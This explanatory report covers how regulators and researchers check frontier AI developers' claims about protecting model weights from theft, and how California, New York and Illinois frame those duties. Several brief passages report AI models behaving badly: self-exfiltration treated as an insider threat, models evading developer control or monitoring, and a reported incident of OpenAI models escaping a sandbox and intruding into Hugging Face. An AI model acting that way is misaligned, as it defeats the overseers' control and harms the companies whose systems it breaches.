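# How regulators check frontier AI developers' cybersecurity claims

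## What developers claim about security and what it means to verify it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and many of them publish statements about how they protect those models from theft. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some developers to make such statements, and regulators use them to judge whether a developer is meeting its obligations. Verifying a statement means testing it against evidence that does not rest only on the developer's word. How thoroughly a regulator can do this depends a good deal on exactly what the developer has claimed.

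### What a thief would take

Developers' security claims mostly concern model weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. After training, these numbers are what the developer owns. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly defines a model weight as a number that is adjusted in training and helps shape what the model produces from a given input. Security engineers use the word "exfiltration" for copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission.

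Anyone who copies a model's weights more or less has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, explains why. Producing weights takes data, algorithmic know-how and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights takes only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning its layout before training begins. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

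According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the limits on what a model will do are in its weights or in parts closely tied to them, so someone who stole the model could remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version. The developer could not switch off the stolen copy or monitor how the thief used it.

It is hard to know how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft. The lack of publicly documented thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND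 interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Naming the attacker

A claim that model weights are secure means little unless the developer specifies which attackers they are secure against. An amateur hacker, a criminal gang, a disgruntled researcher with a valid login and a foreign intelligence service require different defences. RAND consulted about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and defined a Security Level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions and extends the scale from weights to research know-how.

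| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far better access |
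| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate the jump from SL3 to SL4. A state service can intercept communications, work under legal cover and reuse tools built for earlier targets, so an attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. Insiders also matter above SL3, since a state can bribe, blackmail or place an employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

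RAND worded the definitions cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker: a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations of its class. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written with security staff from AI companies, is meant to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029. Its requirements give some idea of how far off SL5 is. They include a network with no outside connections, a separate enclave for the weights inside a single building, and a physical cap on how much data can leave that enclave.

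Developers' public promises, where they exist, are mostly for lower security levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which matches the description of SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

The scale is ambiguous in a way that matters for checking. RAND defined each level by the attacker it stops, but also drew up a benchmark for each, listing the measures that experts thought a system would need at a minimum. A developer that announces "we are at SL3" might mean that it would probably stop a criminal syndicate, or only that it has put the measures on the SL3 list in place. RAND warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts mostly agreed about the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5.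 Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

### Three different claims

Security statements come in three kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- An existence claim: the developer has a certain control, meaning a single protective measure.
- An effectiveness claim: the control does what it is supposed to do.
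- A resistance claim: the whole system would withstand a named class of attacker.

A developer might realistically announce that two people must approve any access to its weights, since RAND lists approval by several people among its SL3 measures. An outsider can check that the control exists by reading the written policy and looking at the setting in the access software, which might take an hour.

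Checking that the two-approval rule works takes longer. The outsider could file a request with only one approval to see whether the software refuses it, then review a sample of past requests to see whether the second approver ever rejected one or simply approved them all. The outsider could also check whether an administrator acting alone can switch the rule off.

Suppose the control passes all of these checks, but six months earlier a research team copied the weights to a second cluster that requires only a password. An attacker who finds that copy can steal the weights without going through the two approvers. RAND counts extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and notes that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and finds that extra investment against one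 category does not make up for a gap in another.

A resistance claim therefore covers every route at once. A single open route refutes it, and showing that other routes are closed does not quite prove it, particularly since RAND assumes that capable states know of routes that the experts do not. The claim is also about probability. If a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping any single operation by a state service, and the service makes ten independent attempts, the chance that the system stops them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, across all their targets. A developer could honestly claim that its system is likely to stop an attack without being able to claim that it is likely to keep the weights safe through repeated attacks.

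Evidence about single controls is much better at disproving a developer's claim that it can resist certain attackers than at establishing it. If a developer says it can stop criminal syndicates but has no programme for detecting insiders, a regulator can doubt the claim without staging an attack. RAND recommended its benchmarks for roughly this use, to identify organisations that consistently fall short of what experts would expect at a given security level.

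### Whose word each form of checking rests on

Regulators in other fields have several ways of dealing with company claims. These differ in whose statements the regulator relies on, though people often call them all "oversight".

Disclosure means that the developer publishes a statement or files it with an authority. It relies entirely on the developer's word, but it is still useful because it puts the claim in writing, so an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor can later compare it with the facts.

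Certification means that a company's executives sign a statement that the company meets a requirement. The claim still comes from the company, but a named person now has a reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

In an audit, someone other than the people responsible for the work systematically checks evidence against stated criteria. Relying on the result means trusting the auditor and partly the developer, since the developer supplies most of the records and the auditor usually looks at a sample. The criteria also limit what the audit can show, because an auditor who works from a list of controls will report on that list, which may not cover the second cluster in the example above. Auditors are one kind of independent assessor, which is any outside person or body that examines a developer and reports on it.

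In an inspection, officials themselves examine a developer's records, systems or building. The findings rest on what those officials see, which depends on whether they know where to look.

Testing means exercising a control, or attacking the system, to see what happens. It is the evidence that depends least on anyone's word, though a reader still has to trust the tester's account, skill and freedom to explore the system. Under RAND's benchmarks, testing becomes more demanding at each security level (SL). Outside reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3 a developer should bring in an elite external team with access to design and code, and at SL4 testers should try to exfiltrate the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. If such a team fails, the developer has evidence about how the system would hold up against attackers of similar ability. A team of ten people working for a few months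 is close to what RAND describes as a criminal syndicate and far short of what it describes as a top-priority state operation.

These forms mix in practice. An auditor may read a tester's report, and an executive may sign a certification on the strength of an audit. The question for any combination is at which step someone other than the developer last examined the evidence itself.

### The laws that put these claims before regulators

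California was the first US state to require large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, their cybersecurity practices. The requirement is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The act took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

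New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit don't begin until January 1, 2028. California and Illinois define a "large frontier developer" as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

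Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure their cyber and physical security. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025 that explains how to do this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that companies have an incentive to sign the code because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the act.

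The state laws are often described as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for California's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain powers to check what the companies say. The paper adds that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

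A developer that published all the evidence for its security claims would weaken its security, a problem that most other corporate disclosures have only mildly or not at all. To make a resistance claim believable, a developer would need to show where every copy of the weights is stored, who can approve access, what the monitoring catches and which tests the system failed. An intelligence service would want the same information. RAND acknowledged that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share outside the company, and its measures for SL4 include protecting sensitive details about the weight security system.

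The California statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lets a developer redact passages when necessary to protect its cybersecurity. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Illinois adopted the same rule for published documents. It also gives the yearly auditor access to the unredacted versions, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

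## Which statements in published frameworks can be checked

Someone can check a security statement if they can say in advance what evidence would show it to be false. No evidence could contradict a developer's statement that it takes network security seriously. If the developer instead states that no server holding the weights of its newest model, at any site, has had a direct connection to the public internet since March 1, a single connected server would disprove the statement. This statement specifies a security measure, a scope and a starting date, which together determine what counts as a counterexample. A claim to resist attacks also needs a scope and a starting date, but it must specify a class of attacker instead of a security measure.

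A promise's scope is easy to overlook. Copies of the weights may sit in a training cluster, on the machines that answer customers' requests and in an outside cloud company's data centres, so a promise about "our models" could cover the copies in all of these places or in only one. Similarly, a rule that binds researchers may not bind contractors or system administrators.

Much of what developers write about security makes no claim about current protection, and some of it is aspiration. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of certain very capable models reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone.

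Other passages are plans. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress against them. Outsiders can sometimes check a plan when a milestone falls due. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had set as a goal. Whether the projects began is a factual question, but a regulator would learn very little from the answer about how hard the weights are to steal today.

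Developers also describe their methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's security programme uses a "risk-based approach" to allocate resources, a description that would fit almost any allocation.

### The wording in six frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, with dates, and quotes many passages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve developers and quotes some of their security wording. The table draws on both studies and on OpenAI's own text. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced the versions quoted in the table, so those three rows show past wording and may not match the companies' current commitments.

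| Developer | Latest version | Phrase and its source | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 | "ISO 27001 certification" (latest version) | Anyone who can see the certificate |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework v2, July 24, 2026 | "regularly tested and independently reviewed" (latest version) | An assessor with access, in part |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, April 7, 2026 | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" (2025 version) | An assessor with access, in part |
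| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | "At least every twelve months" (latest version, on reviewing the framework) | An assessor with access |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 17, 2026 | "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" (2025 version) | Nobody, as worded |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 30, 2026 | "appropriate information security standards" (2025 version) | Nobody, as worded |

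OpenAI's phrase is the only one here that someone outside the company could test. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate records that an outside body examined an organisation's management system within a stated scope. The certificate is some evidence of an orderly security programme, but it doesn't show that the company could stop a criminal group from stealing the weights. OpenAI also cites SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, but companies usually share the reports only under a confidentiality agreement.

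The passage on weights is more specific. OpenAI lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls, and an assessor with access could test each of these. But OpenAI introduces multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging with "e.g.", as examples of access controls. Zhu, whose coding rules borrow from legal drafting, treats a list after "for example" as illustration and a list after "including" as fixing the scope of a promise. On that reading, OpenAI has promised access controls of some kind and could drop approval by several people without breaking that promise. The word "unreleased" also makes the scope a little unclear. It probably refers to weights that OpenAI hasn't published for download, but it could also mean the weights of models that OpenAI hasn't launched.

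Anthropic's wording is harder to piece together because the company maintains two documents. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was preparing to replace in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A regulator holding a developer to its published framework would start with the compliance document, so missing detail matters more there than in a voluntary policy.

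Anthropic's phrase "regularly tested and independently reviewed" in the compliance document doesn't specify who does the testing, how often, or on which systems. An assessor with access could find out whether any testing had taken place, but not whether one test in two years would break the promise.

Anthropic used to be more specific about this. Zhu documents that in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected audits to sample the controls to see whether they worked, and well-known outside experts to run broad attack tests. However, it had only committed to "develop plans" for such audits. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the passage. The closest remaining text is the sentence in the compliance document, which has more legal weight than the policy but leaves out most of the original commitment.

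Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy mostly refers to safeguards described in other documents. In it, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards it adopted in May 2025. A report Anthropic published that month describes the security half of these safeguards: limits on how fast data can leave the network, a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and control over the software on staff computers. An assessor could test whether these controls exist. But Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the replacements are at least as robust, and an assessor might be unable to settle whether they are.

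Meta's phrase limited access to a model at its highest capability tier to a small number of people. An assessor could count the names on the access list but would then have to decide whether, say, sixty people is a small number. Google DeepMind's phrase is a recommendation, so the company could ignore it without making it false. xAI's phrase does not work as a test, because a company that had implemented any standard at all could call it appropriate.

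Microsoft commits to discussing improvements to its framework at least once every twelve months, where it previously said every six. This governance commitment is one of the easiest in the table to check, because meeting minutes would show whether the company had kept it, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone can steal the weights. The same is true of many promises that outsiders can check without help, such as OpenAI's promise to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, because they concern documents.

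### Which attackers the developers name

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the six about which attackers it does and doesn't aim to stop. It designed the ASL-3 security measures to protect weights against "non-state threat actors". The 2025 policy listed hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams among the groups in scope.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the scope of its security standard. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service would therefore fall outside the standard, even if the operation was crude.

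Exclusions of this kind make a claim weaker and easier to check. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* illustrates this. The post argues that weights can be no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. It concludes that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, because it had committed to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at the host companies, and probably couldn't. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded with a note, which the post's author did not know how to interpret.

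The post doesn't prove a violation, since its author had no access to Anthropic's systems or contracts and concedes some ambiguity about which people at a hosting company the commitment covered. But because Anthropic had named a group of attackers, an outsider could make a specific accusation and the company could have answered it, which would not have been possible with xAI's phrase.

The current policy gives a reader less to check. In the plan for its own security, Anthropic refers back to ASL-3, and it mentions state-backed attackers mainly in its recommendations for the industry. There, Anthropic would base the security standard on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible international safety regime, so a state that joined such a regime would no longer count.

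OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes screening, training and monitoring staff to address insider threats, but it names no outside attacker that the company aims to stop. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which discussed the 2025 version, had called on the company a year earlier to state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't. OpenAI may have given more detail in private. It describes the published document as a summary of the fuller framework it maintains under the EU Code of Practice, and the Code calls for signatories to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their security is meant to stop.

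In 2025, Google DeepMind indirectly specified which attackers it should be able to stop by tying its capability thresholds to RAND's Security Levels, which are defined by type of attacker. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly requires measures that meet RAND's SL3 before a developer builds a model capable of certain cyberattacks. A regulator can tell from this requirement which attackers the measures must stop and when they must be in place, although RAND's scale is ambiguous.

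### How researchers have graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI produced the most detailed grading. They took 65 criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each of the twelve developers on every criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard), with lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers scored the criteria initially, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency.

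Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that copied the best passage any competitor had written on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, the low scores are less informative than the gap between 18 and 54 percent, which shows that companies left out commitments a competitor had already published.

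Scores varied more on security, which the study calls containment, than on any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored 74 percent for describing its security measures, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10, and xAI and Naver zero. Amazon's description filled nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. The company already documents such features for its cloud computing customers, so publishing the detail probably took little extra work.

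Scores for stating how much protection a model needs were quite different from scores for describing security measures. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, Google DeepMind and Meta 75 each, and OpenAI 10. Meta stated a fairly clear target but described almost nothing it would do to reach it, while OpenAI described its measures in some detail but declined to say what level of protection would be enough. A regulator needs both, because it can't judge whether measures are adequate without a target to compare them with.

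Developers scored lowest on evidence. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for showing that their measures would meet their own targets. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25 percent for it.

A statement can earn a high grade without being checkable. G42 earned its 90 percent partly for stating that attackers, including state-sponsored ones, would be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. No test that G42 could realistically commission would establish this broad claim. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that a company with strong security but terse documents would score badly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

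Other ratings measure different things, so their rankings differ. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute uses 33 indicators in six areas of company conduct, and the website AI Lab Watch also covers much more than the frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because it had used firmer language. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an earlier proposal by Jide Alaga and colleagues, set out seven criteria graded from A to F but did not apply them to any company.

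All of these ratings grade what companies publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" only for outside assessment that includes deep access to non-public information, so none of the ratings is an audit by that definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks were still limited, and that no standardised external audits existed.

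### When the text changes

A grade also goes out of date when the developer revises the document, and testers can only check a statement if they know which wording was in force at the time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, and counted a change as "silent" unless the developer's own account of the revision made clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction. By this standard, 64 percent of material changes were silent. The figure was 30 percent on a more lenient count, which excluded changes if the developer had at least mentioned the general topic.

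Security commitments did slightly better, at 55 and 24 percent, but those figures come from only 29 changes. The strict rate of 55 percent could plausibly be as low as 38 or as high as 72 percent. Across all topics, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Zhu used Claude models to code the commitments and settled disputed cases alone, so no second person has checked the judgements. The models' codes often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Individual examples are easier to trust, because the study prints the old and new text together. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic published a changelog for its compliance framework but withdrew the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so nobody can compare the changelog with the texts.

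### The case for vague wording

Developers have three respectable reasons to be imprecise, and they don't all justify the same amount of it.

The case for flexibility is that security tools age quickly, so a developer that had promised to use a particular product might have to keep it after something better appeared. Anthropic made a similar argument when it published its compliance framework, asking for standards that are "flexible, lightweight" and don't lock in technical approaches. This justifies leaving out product names, but not the attacker, the scope or the date, since none of these depends on the choice of tool. California's law also lets developers revise their frameworks if they publish the new text with a justification within thirty days.

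Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, such as the location of every copy of the weights, but they have already published a good deal about their security. In October 2024 Anthropic described seventeen kinds of security control it planned to use, including temporary access to weights with approval from several people, and fake model weights to catch intruders. It said it had kept the overview general to avoid helping attackers, and it labelled the descriptions non-binding. Anthropic evidently thought the information was safe to publish, so secrecy can't be the reason it didn't commit to the controls.

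Legal caution probably explains more of the vague wording than either of the other two reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. Under such a rule, a company lawyer will prefer "appropriate" to "every ninety days". Unclear wording makes a violation harder to prove, but it doesn't reliably keep a company out of trouble. The 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about ambiguous wording.

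Cautious wording makes sense for each company but weakens the system as a whole. The law holds developers to what they write, so a developer that writes little has little to comply with. If a regulator fined precise developers and left vague ones alone, it would encourage all of them to be vague. Public grading encourages precision a little, and a legal minimum for what a security statement must contain could do the same. Precise wording is not foreign to the industry. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft.

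The developers' best defense is that a public framework needn't be precise if an auditor sees the private version. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside auditing can provide accountability without firm public promises. But auditing does this only if the private version is more precise. If the unredacted framework also uses words like "appropriate", the auditor can't check those statements any better than the public can.

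### Rewriting a vague sentence

In its framework OpenAI writes that access to its frontier models "is tightly managed". A checkable version might read:

> Since July 1, 2026, no employee, contractor or administrator acting alone has been able to copy the complete weights of any model we have not published for download, at any site where we or our suppliers store them. We record every exception and report the number to the regulator each January.

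The statement would be false if even one person, acting alone, managed to copy the weights without a recorded exception. An assessor could test this by asking an administrator to try copying a dummy file under the same protections. A former employee could also report having done it. Because the statement covers every site and supplier, the developer couldn't defend it by pointing to a well-guarded main cluster if a second copy was protected only by a password.

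A thief who read that access requires approval from several people would learn that bribing one person isn't enough. This would reveal little new information, because OpenAI already gives such approval as an example of its controls. The statement doesn't reveal where copies of the model are kept, who approves requests or which software enforces the rule. Only the regulator receives the number of exceptions, which might suggest how often staff work around the rule.

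The word "complete" weakens the statement, because an insider could copy 95 percent of the weights, or take them in pieces over several weeks, without making it false. The developer could fix this by stating the largest share that one person can copy, but an insider could use a published figure to decide how much to take at a time. The figure belongs in a confidential version that the regulator can read.

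## What California and New York make developers disclose about security

California and New York both make large frontier developers publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide how much to promise. Neither state requires anything as precise as that sentence about copying the weights. California's law already has a short track record. New York's law borrows heavily from California's in its final text and has not taken effect yet.

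### The duty to publish and comply

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover. The seventh is the developer's cybersecurity practices for keeping people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without authorisation.

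The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The act sets no minimum level of security, so an accurate description of weak protection would satisfy this requirement. The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters more, because a developer that promises two-person approval and then abandons the practice has broken the law. Before 2026, this would mostly have been a breach of a voluntary commitment.

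The security duty covers alteration as well as theft, so a framework should deal with someone who plants a hidden flaw in a model. It also covers partial theft, because the act defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so a thief who takes most of a model has still taken model weights. But the duty applies only to the weights of frontier models, which excludes training code, research know-how, and capable models trained with less computing than the act's threshold.

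### What "unreleased" covers

The act doesn't define "unreleased", a word that is also unclear in OpenAI's framework. If it means "not published for download", the duty covers all such weights, including those behind a commercial chatbot. If it means "not yet available to customers", the duty would end once a company started selling access to the model, although a thief would gain just as much from copying the weights after that.

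The text gives some support for the narrower reading. Before launching a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's "release date". For a model that customers reach only through a website, this can only mean the date of the launch.

The wider reading still seems better. The legislature defined "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, but didn't use that term here. "Unreleased" also describes the weights, not the model, and it makes sense to exempt weights that anyone can already download, since nobody can steal them. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes.

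Even the wider reading leaves some cases unclear. If a developer licenses a copy of its weights to a customer that runs the model on its own servers, that copy is neither public nor entirely under the developer's control, and the act doesn't settle whether the developer has released it. A developer could remove the doubt by stating in its framework that its security practices cover all weights it hasn't published, and it would then have to comply with that statement.

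### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to formal documents, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate either one.

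The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a security chief announces that access to any copy of the weights requires two approvals, without knowing that an old copy on a second cluster needs only a password. The chief made this false statement in good faith, but whether it was reasonable would probably depend on how the company had looked for copies. A recent inventory that missed one cluster would be a much better defence than no inventory.

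The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If the company's framework promised two approvals for every copy, the company has also failed to comply with its framework. The act has no good-faith exception for that failure, so the company could still violate the act even if the exception covers its statement.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a far smaller share. The total could be higher, since the act doesn't define a single violation and the Attorney General might argue that each unprotected copy counts separately. The penalty provision applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about its risk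 management would break the act without facing a penalty under it.

### Redactions and confidential summaries

Developers can redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. No official has to approve the redactions. Developers must describe each one and keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to file that text with the state, so the retention rule mainly helps an investigator who later demands the original.

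The rule also doesn't affect a developer that publishes a short framework in general terms, because that developer has nothing to redact or explain. It is unclear whether the five-year duty would cover a private version, such as the fuller framework behind OpenAI's public summary, if the company never prepared it for publication under the California act.

Large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule in writing. The office receives the summaries through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public can't obtain them through records requests.

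These summaries may touch on weight security, for instance if a model that staff use internally has found a way around the company's monitoring. But the developer both conducts the assessments and writes the summaries, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the assessments themselves.

### A silent theft

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

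Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model in March, and the developer finds traces of the theft in its logs in June. The service is studying the model but has not used it against anyone, so the theft doesn't meet the definition because it has injured nobody.

The theft doesn't fit the other three kinds of critical safety incident either. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack without human supervision or evading its developer's control, and the model played no part in this theft. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the third is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls.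 The act's faster 24-hour deadline, for imminent risks to life, also applies only to critical safety incidents, so the developer has nothing to report.

If the service used the model a year later in an attack that killed someone, the theft might become reportable. But the developer would first have to learn that its stolen model was involved, which would be difficult because it can't monitor the copy. The report would also come too late to help anyone prepare for the attack.

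The developer may stay silent about the theft, but denying it would be legally risky. If it announced in July that its weights had never left its systems, it would probably be making a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. It couldn't use good faith as a defence, because it knew about the logs.

Employees could also report to the state. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report to the Attorney General, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This part of the act defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight theft that results in damage to property. The broader definition affects which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report.

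Other disclosure rules are unlikely to fill the gap. California requires hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (July 2026) pointed out that no similar rule requires AI developers to tell the public about their incidents. Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that they go to legislators and the governor instead, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. A report that shows no thefts of model weights will mean only that no developer reported a theft that injured someone.

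The threshold became a public issue in August 2026, when an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that an intrusion by OpenAI's models into the AI company Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. The company wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

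OpenAI's proposed definition would cover a model that breaks into someone else's systems, but not a spy who breaks into OpenAI's systems and steals a model. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, but Constantin says these are meant to stop models from circumventing internal controls.

Making weight theft reportable would take a new statute. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

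### New York's version

New York came closer to making weight theft reportable. Before its March 2026 amendment, the RAISE Act required developers to report incidents including theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review's summary. California's earlier SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had almost the same list. Under either text, the developer in the example would very likely have had to report the theft in June.

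The amendment replaced much of New York's text with California's but kept several original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The security duty now follows California's wording, so the same uncertainty about "unreleased" weights applies in New York. The definition of a critical safety incident also follows California's, so a silent theft isn't reportable in New York either.

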